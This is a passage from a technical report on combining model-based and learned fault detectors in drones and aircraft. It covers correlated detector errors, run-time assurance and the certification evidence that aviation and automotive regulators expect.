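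To justify the extra work, a hybrid should outperform each of its parts at the same false-alarm rate. Mersha and Dai's results don't show whether theirs does, because the false-alarm rates in the noisy test differed widely and it is unclear how the transformer would perform without its physics term. It is also unclear whether the Kalman filter with the LSTM, the unknown-input observer with the convolutional network, or the flying-wing observer meets this standard.

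### Blending two predictions

*AeroGuard* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fault detector for drones, comes closer to a fair comparison. The detector blends the predictions of an LSTM and a linear model that adjusts itself during flight. The linear model comes from data instead of physics, but it has a similar role to simple equations. The detector then applies two tests to the difference between the measurement and the blended prediction. One looks for single large errors, the other adds up evidence over time, and either can raise the alarm.

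The table shows the number of faulty samples detected and healthy samples wrongly flagged. The linear detector is by Keipour and colleagues, and the LSTM detector is an earlier design that filters its residuals. The first row uses the ALFA recordings, and the other rows use faults injected into data from the team's own quadcopter flights, which lasted 334 seconds in total.

| Test set | Linear detector | AeroGuard | LSTM detector |
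|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA, 105 faulty and 105 healthy samples | 88 detected, 19 false | 98 detected, 14 false | 102 detected, 10 false |
| Bias, 30 and 30 | 23 detected, 13 false | 26 detected, 5 false | 26 detected, 3 false |
| Drift, 30 and 30 | 13 detected, 3 false | 27 detected, 7 false | 16 detected, 11 false |
| Brief spikes, 30 and 30 | 17 detected, 6 false | 23 detected, 1 false | 24 detected, 2 false |
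| Stuck reading, 30 and 30 | 28 detected, 2 false | 29 detected, 5 false | 28 detected, 3 false |

AeroGuard's advantage over the LSTM detector comes entirely from drifts. Across the other four sets, the LSTM detector caught 180 of 195 faults with 18 false alarms, while AeroGuard caught 176 with 25. The test that adds up evidence may explain the result on drifts better than the blending, because that test suits faults that grow slowly and the linear detector lacks it.

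These counts do not compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rate, but Li and colleagues also plot ROC curves for ALFA, which show the detection rate at every false-alarm rate. AeroGuard's curve lies well above the linear detector's and close to those of two LSTM detectors. Adding the linear model to an LSTM therefore brought little visible benefit on these recordings, although the two LSTM detectors are other published designs, so the curves do not show how AeroGuard's own LSTM would perform alone. The 105 faulty samples are also not independent, because they come from at most 37 sequences with a fault.

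The blending rule has a side effect. It gives more weight to whichever prediction is closer to the current measurement. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two prediction errors and have the same sign, the published formulas give a blended error of size

2|*r*₁||*r*₂| / (|*r*₁| + |*r*₂|)

Errors of 10° and 1° give a blended error of 1.8°, or zero if they have opposite signs. Blending suppresses false alarms when one model is wrong, but it can also hide a fault that only one model detects, as can happen when the linear model has adapted to the fault.

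### Combining two alarms

Keeping the detectors separate until each has made its decision avoids this problem, and the engineer can then choose a rule for combining the alarms. Suppose each detector misses 5% of faults and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour. If their errors are independent and either alarm is enough to declare a fault, the system misses a fault only when both detectors do:

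0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The chance that at least one detector gives a false alarm in an hour is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the rule requires both detectors to raise an alarm, the system misses a fault when either detector misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same hour is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

Accepting an alarm from either detector is more effective than lowering one detector's threshold. If a Gaussian residual has one chance to cross the threshold after a fault, lowering the threshold until false alarms double from 1% to 2% an hour would cut misses only from 5% to about 3.8%, because a small change in a high threshold has a proportionally much larger effect on false alarms than on misses.

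Accepting either alarm gives the delay of the faster detector, and requiring both gives that of the slower one. For the Vireo fault detected in 8.3 seconds with one residual per elevon and 14.7 seconds with three models, requiring both alarms would exceed the 9-second limit.

### Why errors coincide

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If each detector misses a fraction *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a fault with probability

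*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calculates a similar case for software unrelated to vehicles. Two steps that each fail 5% of the time would fail together 0.25% of the time if their failures were independent. With a correlation measured in that software, they fail together 1.67% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The table uses the same value for misses and false alarms.

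| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.3 | Hourly false alarms, independent | Hourly false alarms, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Either alarm | 0.25% | 1.7% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Both alarms | 9.8% | 8.3% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

Correlation weakens the main benefit of each rule and slightly reduces its cost. With perfect correlation, the second detector would change nothing.

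Gusts can correlate the false alarms of two detectors even if the detectors share no parts. Suppose 5% of hours are gusty, and each detector has a 20% chance of a false alarm in a gusty hour and none otherwise. Each then gives a false alarm in 1% of hours. Even if the detectors respond independently within a gusty hour, both give a false alarm in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of hours. That is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all hours. Requiring the alarms to come within seconds of each other would remove most chance coincidences, but not those caused by a gust that disturbs both residuals at once.

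Detectors with different designs can still miss the same difficult faults. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and each of two detectors independently misses half of the hard faults and no others. Each then misses 5% of all faults, and both miss the same 2.5%, ten times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all faults. Two of the three Vireo detectors missed one fault out of eleven, the same one, and all three were slow to detect an elevon stuck close to its commanded angle in straight flight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in hard cases.

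Shared sensors set a lower limit on missed faults. If 1% of faults leave no trace in the signals that both detectors receive, the pair misses at least 1%, however good the software is. Shared data can also make both detectors fail together. If an engineer fits the model's constants and trains the network on the same calm flights, both detectors may fail in wind. If recordings labelled healthy include a slipped servo, both may treat that fault as normal. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, warns that channels built differently may still depend on the same protective equipment. For example, if two detectors trigger the same parachute, neither can deploy it when the release mechanism jams.

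The engineer therefore has to test the pair together. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 5% of faults, the engineer needs to test it on 59 independent faults without a miss. To show that the pair misses less than 0.25%, the engineer needs 1,197 independent faults, each caught by at least one detector. Multiplying the two 5% limits also gives 0.25% without the larger test, but this assumes that the detectors miss faults independently, which the larger test should establish.

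### Letting the learned detector advise

The two alarms can have different levels of authority. A simple monitor with fixed equations, a fixed threshold and a short persistence rule, which engineers can check line by line, can control the parachute or the switch to another control law. The learned detector can send its alarms to a remote pilot or a maintenance log, or trigger a manoeuvre that makes a suspected fault easier to detect, such as turning round to separate wind from an airspeed error. A false alarm from the learned detector then takes up attention or a little flying time, and the monitor still detects as many faults as it would alone.

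Operators may also want to let the learned detector suppress the monitor's alarms, to avoid unnecessary parachute releases. The system would then respond only when both raise an alarm. In familiar conditions, misses would rise from 5% to 9.8% if errors are independent. If the learned detector missed half of all faults with a new payload, the system would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%, even though the monitor still missed only 5%. Engineers could no longer rely on proofs or tests of the monitor alone, because every response would also depend on the learned detector.

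*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies safer ways to use the learned detector's information in a driverless car. A neural network drives, and a simple lidar-based detector brakes if the network misses an obstacle. At a distance *x*, the simple detector is certain to find a stationary obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. But it also brakes for harmless obstacles beside the lane. Bansal and colleagues let it use the network's estimate of the lane, so that when an obstacle is in the next lane, it releases the throttle instead of braking.

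In simulation, the car with the simple detector finished one of ten runs past such an obstacle without the lane information and seven of ten with it, with no collisions in either case. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the network missed it, the car using only the network collided in all ten runs, while both versions with the simple detector stopped in time.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the check can use the lane estimate and still protect against a missed obstacle, provided the lane and obstacle functions do not feed into each other. The guarantee would not hold if the check used an output that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one error could then affect both the detector and the check. Protection is also weaker when the lane and obstacle functions fail together. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the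 time without the check, and a lane error misleads the check half the time. When both functions fail, the chance of an unsafe action is 20% if the check ignores the lane estimate and 56% if it uses it.

The proof assumes that all sensors work, which limits its use for fault detection, because a broken sensor is one of the main cases a fault detector has to handle. In the simulated car, one network estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar, so a faulty camera could affect both functions even though neither feeds into the other.

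An engineer can also limit the learned detector's influence directly, so that its errors don't remove the protection entirely. The detector might be allowed to delay the monitor's alarm by at most 1 second, which the designer would subtract from the Vireo's 9, or to trigger a milder response, such as warning the pilot before releasing the parachute.

A simple monitor also makes it easier to reason about the pair. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel that sometimes fails and a channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. If the simple channel does have a flaw, the worst case is that it fails every time the complex one does. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, this gives a conservative limit:

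P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

If the learned detector misses 5% of faults and there is a 10% chance that the monitor has a flaw, the limit on the chance that both miss a fault is 0.5%. The limit applies only when either alarm can start the response, so it does not cover a learned detector that only advises or one that can silence the monitor. It also requires a monitor that could plausibly be perfect. A threshold on a noisy residual will sometimes miss a small fault even if its code is correct, so the argument suits cruder checks, such as one for a large difference between actual and commanded tilt.

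Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) warn in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a safety monitor may become less effective as the learned component beside it improves. The same could happen when a model-based fault detector is combined with a learned one. Suppose the learned detector misses 100 of 1,000 faults and the model-based detector catches 90 of those, leaving ten undetected. After retraining, the learned detector misses only 20, but they are the hardest to detect, and the model-based detector catches ten. Ten faults still go undetected, whereas an engineer who assumed that the model-based detector would keep catching 90% of the missed faults would have expected only two. Each retrained version therefore needs a new test together with the model-based detector.

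## Making the safety case to a regulator

The safety case for a fault detector depends on what the vehicle does with an alarm. A detector that only writes to a maintenance log needs little evidence. If it can release a parachute or change the control law by itself, the engineer has to show how often it will miss a fault, how often it will act when there is no fault, and how much harm each error can do.

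### Severity of a missed fault and of a wrong response

Aircraft engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, a list of the ways a function can go wrong and the effect of each on the aircraft and people. A fault detector needs at least two entries, one for a missed fault and one for a wrong response. A missed fault is as severe as the fault itself when nothing responds to it. The severity of a wrong response depends on its effect on a healthy vehicle, which can change during a flight. For example, a parachute released by mistake close to the ground may not have time to open. In the 737 MAX crashes and on Qantas Flight 72, the control surfaces worked, and the danger came from software that responded to false sensor data.

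Suppose an actuator jams once in 100,000 hours, and both an undetected jam and a wrong response would destroy the aircraft. If the limit for each is one in a billion hours, the detector may miss one jam in 10,000 but may trigger a wrong response only once in a billion hours. The limit on misses is looser because a miss does harm only when the actuator has also jammed. Even so, proving by testing alone that the detector meets this limit would take about 30,000 jams without a miss.

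The detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. If it fails at a rate *λ*_d and a self-test runs every *T* hours, it is out of action for an average fraction *λ*_d*T*/2 of the time. With jams at a rate *λ*_a, the rate of jams that occur while the detector is out of action is

*λ*_a*λ*_d*T* / 2

If the detector fails once in 10,000 hours and the self-test runs every 100 hours, this comes to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit. A self-test every 2 hours would just meet the limit but leave no allowance for faults that a working detector misses.

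### Probability targets and assurance levels

For transport aeroplanes, the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B and its European equivalent link the severity of a failure to a maximum average probability per flight hour. Severity also determines a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test the system.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
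|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (a guide only) | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from accident statistics. Regulators took a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the result among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

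Smaller aircraft can have looser targets. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, sets these limits on catastrophic failures for passenger aircraft that take off vertically:

| Vertical take-off aircraft | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying paying passengers or flying over congested areas | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Other use, 7 to 9 passengers | 10⁻⁹ | A |
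| Other use, 2 to 6 passengers | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| Other use, at most one passenger | 10⁻⁷ | C |

Many drone operations in Europe use a risk assessment called SORA instead. It assigns each operation a level from I to VI, based on the people and aircraft the operation could endanger. The levels correspond roughly to permitted rates of losing control, from once in ten hours at level I to once in a million hours at level VI. A 1.28 kg Vireo flown within sight over open land might not need this assessment.

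An assurance level specifies how rigorously software must be developed, not how likely it is to fail. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. The objectives are meant to prevent or find mistakes in development. Software that meets all 71 can still miss a small fault in a noisy signal, because it may correctly implement a detector that isn't sensitive enough. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the detector performs, as well as how it was developed.

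Combining independent systems can lower the level each one needs. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows a catastrophic failure condition to depend on two independent parts, one developed to level A and the other to level C. A learned detector might therefore qualify at level C beside a conventional monitor at level A, but only if the engineer can show that the two are independent and that no error in the learned detector could be hazardous or catastrophic by itself.

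### Evidence for each kind of detector

The table sets out the evidence a regulator is likely to want for an aircraft.

| Evidence | Model-based detector | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fault sizes, time limit, false-alarm rate and the range in which the equations must hold | The same performance figures, the operating conditions and the data needed to cover them |
| Traceability | From each requirement to an equation, its constants and the code | From each requirement to datasets, training settings and one fixed version of the model |
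| Validation | Flights and bench tests that compare the equations with the vehicle | Checks that recordings are complete, correctly labelled and representative |
| Operating conditions | Residuals at the extremes of speed, weight and wind | Recordings and independent test flights in every part of the permitted range |
| Robustness | Tests with altered constants, noise and disturbances | Tests with noise, small input changes and unfamiliar conditions |
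| Software verification | Reviews, tests of each requirement and measures of code coverage | The same for the code that runs the network, plus a comparison of the trained and onboard versions |
| Monitoring in service | Changes in residuals and in the vehicle's constants | Changes in inputs and scores, and control over retraining |

Many of the entries for learned detectors come from EASA's idea of learning assurance, which extends ordinary development assurance to the data and the training process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes its objectives. Applicants must set data-quality requirements, test the model on independent data, give a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new data, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it.

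Ordinary software tests are not enough for a neural network, as code coverage shows. For the rule "declare a fault if the residual is above the threshold and the aircraft is airborne", level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests do this: a high residual in the air, a high residual on the ground and a low residual in the air. A neural network has almost no such decisions, and every input passes through nearly all of its neurons. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. That test would reveal little about how the network treats other inputs.

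Rounding a trained network's weights so that it can run on board an aircraft can make it miss faults. For example, a network trained with high-precision numbers may give a window of data an anomaly score of 1.004, while the onboard version gives 0.996. If the threshold is 1, the onboard version misses a fault that the original caught in the laboratory. Engineers can look for such cases by running the same recordings through both versions.

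Operating conditions are hard to turn into data requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on this step. For example, if the operating manual permits flight in winds of up to 12 metres per second, the engineer still has to decide how many recordings to make at 10 to 12 metres per second, in how many directions and with which payloads. EASA has funded research on whether data represent real operation and how well models generalise to new cases.

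A model-based detector avoids only some of this work. Engineers estimated the Vireo's constants from flight recordings and set the detector's thresholds from two healthy flights, so a regulator could ask whether those flights were representative too. However, an engineer can check the signs and sizes of the few constants in the roll equation against physics, which is impossible for a network's 100,000 weights.

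### From test accuracy to an hourly failure rate

The hazard targets limit failures per flight hour, while a test accuracy gives the share of test cases that a detector classified correctly. To convert one to the other for missed faults, the engineer needs the rate *λ*ᵢ at which each kind of fault occurs in service and the probability *m*ᵢ that the detector misses it. The hourly rate of missed faults is

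*H* = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

Suppose a test contains 900 sudden biases and 100 slow ramps, and the detector misses none of the biases and ten of the ramps. It has caught 99% of the test faults. If faults occur once in 10,000 hours and have the same mix as in the test, one goes undetected every million hours. But if 80% of the faults in service are slow ramps, the rate is

0.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

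This is eight times higher, although the detector and its test accuracy are the same. The miss probabilities can also vary with airspeed, payload and weather, so the engineer may need a separate estimate for each condition, weighted by how often the vehicle operates in it.

The engineer calculates false alarms per hour by multiplying the error rate per healthy window by the number of windows in an hour. At ten windows a second, a detector that classifies 99.9% of healthy windows correctly wrongly flags about 36 an hour. Even no errors on 10,000 independent healthy windows would be consistent with about 11 false alarms an hour. The evidence would be weaker if the windows came from only a few flights.

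These conversions apply to model-based detectors as well.

### What a proof establishes

A proof about a model-based detector has the form "if these assumptions hold, the failure probability is at most this". The actual probability is therefore bounded by

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | assumptions hold) + P(assumptions do not hold)

Keijzer and colleagues' oscillation detector is proven not to give false alarms while the hydraulic pressure and other uncertain quantities stay within assumed limits. If the pressure went outside its limits in one hour out of 10,000, the proof would guarantee only that false alarms occur in at most one hour out of 10,000. The true rate could be much lower, because a pressure slightly outside the limits might not cause an alarm, but the engineer would need other evidence to show that.

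The aircraft could measure the pressure and suspend the detector whenever the pressure is out of range. That would restore the guarantee against false alarms but leave the control surface unmonitored while the detector is suspended. The safety case would then have to show that an oscillation is unlikely to begin during that time, or that another check would catch it.

A proof of a detector's reliability can also be wrong, as Hu and Seiler discovered about their false-alarm bound, so a safety case for a serious hazard needs an independent check of the mathematics. Statistical guarantees for learned detectors also depend on assumptions. For example, conformal calibration limits false alarms only if future flights are exchangeable with the calibration flights, and a new payload or season can break that assumption.

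### The claims that each failure mode undermines

A safety case divides the overall claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. The table shows which claim fails in each situation and what could restore it.

| Failure mode | Claim it undermines | Evidence that could restore the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model mismatch | The residual separates healthy from faulty vehicles in all permitted conditions | Flights at the extremes of speed, weight and balance; measured limits on model error |
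| Distribution shift | Error rates from the tests also apply in operation | Tests on new vehicles and in new weather; an onboard check for unfamiliar conditions; monitoring in service |
| Unknown fault | The detector covers the faults that could endanger the vehicle | Analysis of how each component can fail; tests on withheld kinds of fault; a simple check on the vehicle's overall behaviour |
| False alarm | Wrong responses are rare enough for the harm they can do | Long fault-free operation with the response disabled; tests of the response on a healthy vehicle |
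| Shared cause | The detector and its backup fail independently | Analysis of shared sensors, power, software and training data; tests of both together |

Restricting the vehicle's use is sometimes easier than collecting more evidence. The Vireo's fixed-speed model underestimates the roll rate by 23% at 20 metres per second. Limiting the aircraft to 17 metres per second would reduce that error to about 9%.

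The claim about unknown faults is the hardest to support, because an engineer cannot test a fault that nobody has thought of. Fleet records offer a rough estimate of how often such faults will occur. According to the Good–Turing formula, the probability that the next fault will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of faults. If a fleet has recorded 200 faults, and six kinds occurred only once, the next fault has about a 3% chance of being new. If faults occur once per 10,000 hours, a new kind would appear about once every 330,000 hours.

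The estimate assumes that the mix of faults stays the same, so a change of motor supplier could make it useless. It also doesn't show how dangerous the new faults are. But it can show that a fault list is too short for the target. If one in a hundred of these new faults were catastrophic and undetected, the rate of such faults would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well above 10⁻⁹.

### Standards for road vehicles

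ISO 26262 covers hazards that result from faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of possible injuries, how often the vehicle is in a situation where they could occur, and how easily the driver or other people could prevent them. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car has no driver to correct its steering, so a hazard may get a higher level than it would in an ordinary car.

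For level D, ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. It also uses diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failure rate that its checks detect or control. If a steering sensor has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a check with 99% coverage leaves 10⁻⁸, which is the whole allowance. A check with 90% coverage leaves 10⁻⁷, ten times the allowance. Coverage depends on how often each kind of failure occurs, so an engineer can't take it directly from the share of test cases that a detector caught.

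The standard also defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to the resulting hazard if nothing responds. Detection and response must both finish within this interval, just as they must finish within the Vireo's 9 seconds.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as those caused by the limits of a sensor or algorithm. It applies, for example, if a learned detector mistakes the vibration of a rough road for a wheel fault and stops the car in fast traffic. Distribution shift can cause the same kind of hazard. The engineer looks for situations that trigger such errors, including ones not yet known, and gathers evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

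ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for systems that use AI. It covers requirements on data, training, testing and monitoring, and the argument that connects them to the vehicle's safety. A learned fault detector could need ISO 26262 for the faults it must catch, ISO 21448 for its errors when the car has no fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 for its development.

UL 4600, which covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle, requires the developer to justify each claim and then monitor indicators that could disprove it. It does not prescribe a technology or a maximum accident rate. Suppose the safety case claims that the detector misses at most 1% of faults, and mechanics find that it missed five of the first 100 faults. If the claim were true and the faults independent, the chance of five or more misses would be at most about 0.3%. The developer would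 have to revise the claim or improve the detector.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a fault detector in a driverless car does not normally get the kind of separate government approval an aircraft system needs.

### Limiting a learned detector with run-time assurance

ASTM F3269 describes how to use a complex function on an aircraft without proving that the function is always right. A simpler monitor checks for unsafe behaviour, and if it detects any, a switch transfers control to a recovery function that engineers have assured by conventional means. The first edition, from 2017, applied to unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition widened the scope to aircraft generally.

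The arrangement can limit the harm from a detector's false alarms. If a learned detector reports a stuck elevon and the autopilot changes its control law, the monitor can then check whether the bank angle stays within limits, and restore the ordinary control law if it doesn't. This works only for reversible responses. A parachute release can't be reversed, so the monitor would have to check the evidence beforehand.

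Missed faults are harder to limit this way. A detector that misses a fault gives the same output as it would on a healthy aircraft, so the monitor needs its own way to detect the fault or its effects. A tilt limit, for instance, would catch a stuck elevon once the aircraft had rolled too far, but perhaps too late to recover. The engineer then has to give the tilt monitor the assurance level that the hazard requires, and show that it acts early enough for the aircraft to recover.

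*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It concluded that assurance and certification must still advance significantly before AI can be safely integrated into safety-critical aircraft systems.

### European rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

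NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works together with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) defines Level 3 as automation with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned detector that warns a remote pilot would probably be Level 1. One that changes the control law while a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2. If nobody supervises, it would be Level 3 and outside the proposal's scope.

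EASA addressed Level 3 in the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, released on 3 June 2026. The paper also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA has used earlier issues to set conditions for individual applicants.

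Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under those earlier issues, EASA would initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, with training finished before the model goes into service. The machine-learning part of the system also could not contain any level A or B items, though this limit does not cover conventional parts of the same system.

The joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, describes a first issue for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, limited to supervised models that do not change in service and to level C or below. An applicant whose hazard assessment calls for level A or B cannot use the standard.

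The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Documents with supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

The restriction to supervised learning could exclude some detectors intended for unforeseen faults. A classifier trained on labelled faults is supervised, but an autoencoder trained only on healthy flights learns without fault labels, and engineers usually class it as unsupervised. A model that predicts the next measurement is closer to supervised learning, because the value actually recorded serves as the correct answer. Keipour and colleagues' detector would face a different obstacle, because it keeps adjusting its equations during flight. An applicant would have to agree with the regulator on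 how the standard applies to each design.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began with individual projects instead of a general AI rule. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The agency plans to focus early approvals on fixed models with limited safety effects. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. A fault detector, for example, could learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

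An applicant with a new kind of system negotiates an issue paper with the FAA, recording how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was at level D, and the pilot could ignore its advice. Collins supplied the network's design and intended operating conditions, details of its training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper, which establishes a route to approval for this function but not for a detector that acts by itself.

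Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to cover. For a network that estimates how far an aileron is from its commanded angle, they would mean roughly the following:

- Precision: how closely the estimates match the known offsets in the recorded data.
- Behaviour: what the network does inside and outside its permitted conditions.
- Expected error: how large its errors are likely to be on new flights.
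- Level of confidence: how certain the engineer can be of those figures.
- Sensitivity: how much the estimate changes when, say, the roll-rate reading shifts slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the recordings cover every permitted combination of speed, command and load.

The FAA wants evidence about the finished model and is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much. A manufacturer could therefore have to prepare separate evidence for the FAA and EASA. A model-based detector avoids this problem because both regulators already accept the same software standard for conventional code.

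For functions above level D, the FAA is studying an approach called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues that the specification captures what the system should do (intent), that the system does it in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless enough (innocuity). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tries this approach on a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown.

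Paul and colleagues had also considered two learned battery monitors. One would switch the aircraft's electronics to backup power when the main battery failed, and the other would switch from electric to fuel-based propulsion. Either would have directly tested how to certify a learned fault detector that can act by itself. They chose the runway system because its AI model was more complex, an implementation already existed, and the results would be easier to publish. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy.

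### What regulators have approved

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the FAA or EASA approving a learned onboard fault detector for a safety-critical function. Regulators do not publish the details of every approval, so an unannounced one is possible, but the published guidance would not yet support approval at levels A or B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve the first AI systems by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warnings and detection of other aircraft as likely first uses. Neither involves detecting faults in the aircraft itself. By contrast, model-based monitors for oscillating control surfaces are already certified and fly on the A380 and A350.

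At present, a learned detector has the best chance of approval if it stays fixed after training and only advises, or if a conventional monitor protects against its errors. Similarly, the UK's military aviation regulator (MAA, 2025) recommends fixed models, high-quality training data and a defined range of operating conditions for early uses, and notes that system design can make the AI component less critical. EASA suggests that authorities ask for the following at the first meeting with an applicant: the detector's intended function, operating limits, data sources and validation evidence, the role of any human, and the plan for monitoring the detector in service.
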